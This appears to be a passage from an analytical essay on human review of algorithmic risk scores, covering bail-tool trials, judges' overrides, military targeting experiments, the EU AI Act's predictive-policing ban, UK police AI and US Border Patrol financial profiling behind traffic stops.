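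The final results in Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, show that the scores changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45 percent when they saw the score and 58 percent when they didn't. But the rate of new criminal activity across all cases was similar, at 28 percent with scores and 27 percent without. Violent crime, missed court dates, time in jail and racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

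*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to test whether scores improved individual decisions. Court records don't show who would have behaved well without bail, but randomly choosing which hearings include scores makes it possible to estimate how many decisions improved. Suppose that in 1,000 hearings without scores, commissioners release 600 people who then behave well, and that in 1,000 hearings with scores, they release 610. Because the hearings were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The scores must therefore have spared about 10 people needless bail, even though nobody knows who they are.

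In the real data, the scores made no significant difference to how often commissioners set needless bail or released someone who then offended. Commissioners agreed with the tool in 70 percent of cases when they hadn't seen its recommendation and 76 percent when they had. The share of defendants who got cash bail stayed close to 25 percent.

The score never decided alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, they found that the score would have led to significantly more needless bail than the commissioners' own decisions, especially for non-white defendants. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases. For violent crime, the commissioners did better than the score as long as needless bail is considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. That conclusion doesn't follow if a missed violent crime is considered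 ten times as bad as needless bail.

Human review therefore held back a tool that was harsher than the people using it, but the tool didn't help them decide. Griffin and colleagues suggest this was probably because the scores did little to separate risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and because bail would improve the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. If the 5 percent estimate is right, even excellent scores, reviewed well, could have prevented little crime.

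*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), announced that the county would provide scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

Human reviewers can be harsher than the system they review. In the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues analysed, the PSA advised release but the judge set cash bail in 53 percent of all cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, and in 46 percent of those where the judge did.

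### When judges overrule the software

Critics of these tools often worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow software even when it is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of it in research on courts. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence on judges faded over time.

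Judges who overrule the software often do so badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied bail decisions in an American city where judges could reject an algorithm's recommendation. NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that judges overruled 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done releasing the same number of people. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. Most judges' choices about when to overrule it were no better than random.

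The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to relevant facts that it didn't use, such as substance abuse and ability to pay bail. The study included only 62 judges, so this description of the good ones is tentative.

The Dane County trial, in which people did better than the score, made a different comparison, so these results don't necessarily contradict it. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm chose whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioners with the tool's actual recommendations, which included a harsher cut-off. A tool can rank people better than most judges do and still recommend bail too often. A court could therefore use people to check the cut-off, but let a judge depart from the ranking only if measurements of that judge's overrides show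 that they do it well.

### Review under time pressure

Military reviewers often have less time than judges. In a 2025 experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, compared with 9 percent for members of the public of similar age and education tested in 2022.

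Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, but this probably overstates the cadets' distrust. Given the design, cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds, and they calculate their percentages from 516. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include some in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so keeping that answer wasn't a rejection.

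A larger experiment gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the algorithm. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

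These experiments seem to conflict with reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. They could both be accurate, because participants in a study don't have a commander asking for more targets. The West Point cadets also had to form their own view before seeing any advice, while an officer reviewing a target list starts with the software's answer. Quick approval also doesn't always reflect trust in a machine. Kahn and colleagues note that senior officers may adopt procedures that have staff rely on software more than its accuracy warrants.

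Shereshevsky is more concerned about the number of targets. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require armies to attack all of them, and armies have often lacked the capacity to do so. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process finds 100 lawful targets a year, while software finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Reviewers could reject every unlawful target and still approve far more destruction than before. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that an army without such software might also attack as many targets as it could find.

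Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest presuming that a software-assisted strike is unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. That would prevent officers from justifying very deadly strikes by pointing to a large military advantage. But total harm could still rise with the number of strikes.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond human review by banning AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime *solely* by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ban can cover characteristics such as address, income, health and behaviour, and can also apply to private firms with legal authority to help prevent or detect crime.

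The ban would probably protect the man whose 30 percent rating came from his age, work record and friends' convictions, even if the rating were accurate and the predicted violence very serious. So it works like a side constraint.

The Act makes an exception for software that helps a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police who have a witness and video footage could therefore use software to help analyse a suspect's role. Forecasts of crime by district fall outside the ban because they don't assess individuals. Under the Act's preamble, the ban also doesn't cover tools that predict the location of smuggled goods, for instance from known trafficking routes.

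The word "solely" leaves room for argument. A developer might add a few facts about past offences and claim that the system no longer relies on profiling alone. A score like the PSA would be hard to classify. Most of its inputs come from court records, which officials can verify, but they concern earlier offences, not the one it predicts. A simple points table might not count as AI under the Act.

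Systems that fall outside the ban still count as high-risk and need safeguards such as human intervention, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes a political agreement in May to postpone these requirements until December 2027, though the agreement still needed formal adoption at the time.

Enforcement has barely begun. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it apply only from 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission report. When the Commission wrote the report, member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the ban. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far it can fine public bodies, which include the police forces most likely to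 use such software.

### Police AI in England and Wales

England and Wales have no equivalent ban. In August 2026, Statewatch's *England and Wales* described 70 uses of AI in criminal justice that an academic project called Probable Futures had identified. Police and other agencies were using 27 of the tools and had tried another 27. One tool, at West Yorkshire Police, scores people on how likely they are to reoffend.

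No law specifically governs police use of AI there. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance, said forces were buying technology without fully understanding it. His office found "no evidence" that they followed the national model for deciding what to buy. The government planned a national register of police AI, but forces apparently wouldn't have to complete it and could leave out information for security or commercial reasons. A researcher on the project also told Statewatch that some tools were bringing real benefits. A list of tools doesn't show how many cause harm, but outsiders can't find out without a complete register.

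General laws on equality and data protection still apply, and they treat meaningful human involvement as a main safeguard. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways software could help the human reviewer: withholding its most uncertain predictions, or showing them with a warning. Withholding them may disadvantage minorities, because models are often less certain about groups with less data. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider warnings legally safer, but say it is unclear whether they improve decisions.

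Warnings of this kind would also miss cases where an institution detains many people who each pose little risk. The measure of uncertainty that Sargeant and colleagues use runs from 0 to 1 and peaks when a model estimates a person's risk at 50 percent. In the screening example, each flagged person has a 1.8 percent risk, which scores only 0.13. Because the model rates each of them as almost certainly harmless, no warning would appear, even if the institution had set its threshold low enough to detain all 5,085.

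### A traffic stop in Montana

In the United States, the police usually need a reason to suspect a particular driver before they stop a car. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (2026) showed how they can meet that requirement in form only. It reported that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over people not suspected of any specific crime.

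Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes one case from the investigation. A Border Patrol analyst saw "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" in a man's records and told the Montana Highway Patrol. An officer then stopped him, citing an obstructed licence plate. Officers tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence. They later also charged him with possession with intent to distribute, for marijuana they had found in the car.

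In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's real motive. Many drivers commit some minor violation on a long journey, so police can usually find a reason to stop a driver whom the software has picked. The officer must have grounds to suspect a traffic violation, but doesn't have to justify the prediction that led them to follow the car.

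Border Patrol calls its work "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. Its parent agency, CBP, refused to tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. The units 404 Media identified cover parts of the Canadian and Mexican borders, and CBP wouldn't say whether other units exist.

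A separate Border Patrol programme uses licence plate readers to look for suspicious travel patterns. Former officials told the news agency AP (2025) that Border Patrol had tried to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details.

Secrecy prevents courts from judging how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose analysts flag 1,000 drivers, and police stop them all and find drugs in 20 cars. Those 20 drivers go to court, where the drugs make the stops look justified. The other 980 drive away with a warning about a dirty licence plate. Without records of those 980 stops, a judge can't tell whether the analysis is right 2 percent of the time or 90 percent.

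### Do visible mistakes lower the threshold?

Because mistaken releases attract more attention than needless detentions, officials have a personal reason to act on weak predictions. In the screening example, intervening against someone does 100 units of harm, so the institution should act only on people whose risk is above 11 percent. Suppose officials hear about every missed attack but only one in 20 needless interventions, and weigh only the harm they hear about. They will then count each intervention as 5 units, which lowers their threshold to 0.56 percent, and they will act on all 5,085 flagged people.

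Some judges seem to respond to visible failures. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges' release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony, even though the later defendants had nothing to do with that case. The stronger judges showed no such drop.

Changing who takes the blame can also make judges more lenient. In 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges already knew each defendant's risk category, so the law gave them no new prediction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports Albright's finding that lenient decisions rose by 50 percent among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off but did not change among those just above it. A later version of Albright's study puts the increase at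 30 to 40 percent. Albright attributes the increase to judges being able to share the blame with the legislature if they followed the recommendation and something went wrong.

This evidence makes it plausible that lopsided blame lowers thresholds, but it doesn't show that institutions keep lowering them year after year. Dane County's commissioners faced the same kind of blame and still set bail less often than the software recommended. Recommendations can also make decisions harsher, and McKay notes that new recommendations increased immigration detention.

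### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Publishing error rates has some experimental support. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that their adviser had been tested extensively, compared with 4.6 percent when told that testing was incomplete. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. This suggests that reviewers can use information about reliability. However, more explanation doesn't always help. Sargeant and colleagues cite studies in which people were more likely to accept a model's advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right.

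Outside audits can find problems that go unnoticed in routine use. The Dane County trial showed that the PSA wasn't improving decisions there, and a test of the British reoffending predictors found the faults in the two that predict sexual offences. To protect people from needless intervention, though, audits must examine the threshold for intervening and the effects of doing so, as well as the accuracy of the scores. An auditor could also compare each reviewer's overrides with later outcomes, as Angelova and colleagues did.

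The case for expiry dates rests more on reasoning than on tests. If Dane County's permission to use the PSA had expired when the trial ended, officials would have had to wait for the final results or justify continuing without them. An automatic renewal would have let them continue without doing either.

The right to challenge these systems can work, but slowly. The Pasco County residents waited more than three years for the sheriff's office to settle, and they could sue only because deputies kept coming to their homes. When police stop a driver over a licence plate and then let them go, the driver can't challenge the financial analysis behind the stop, because nobody tells them about it.
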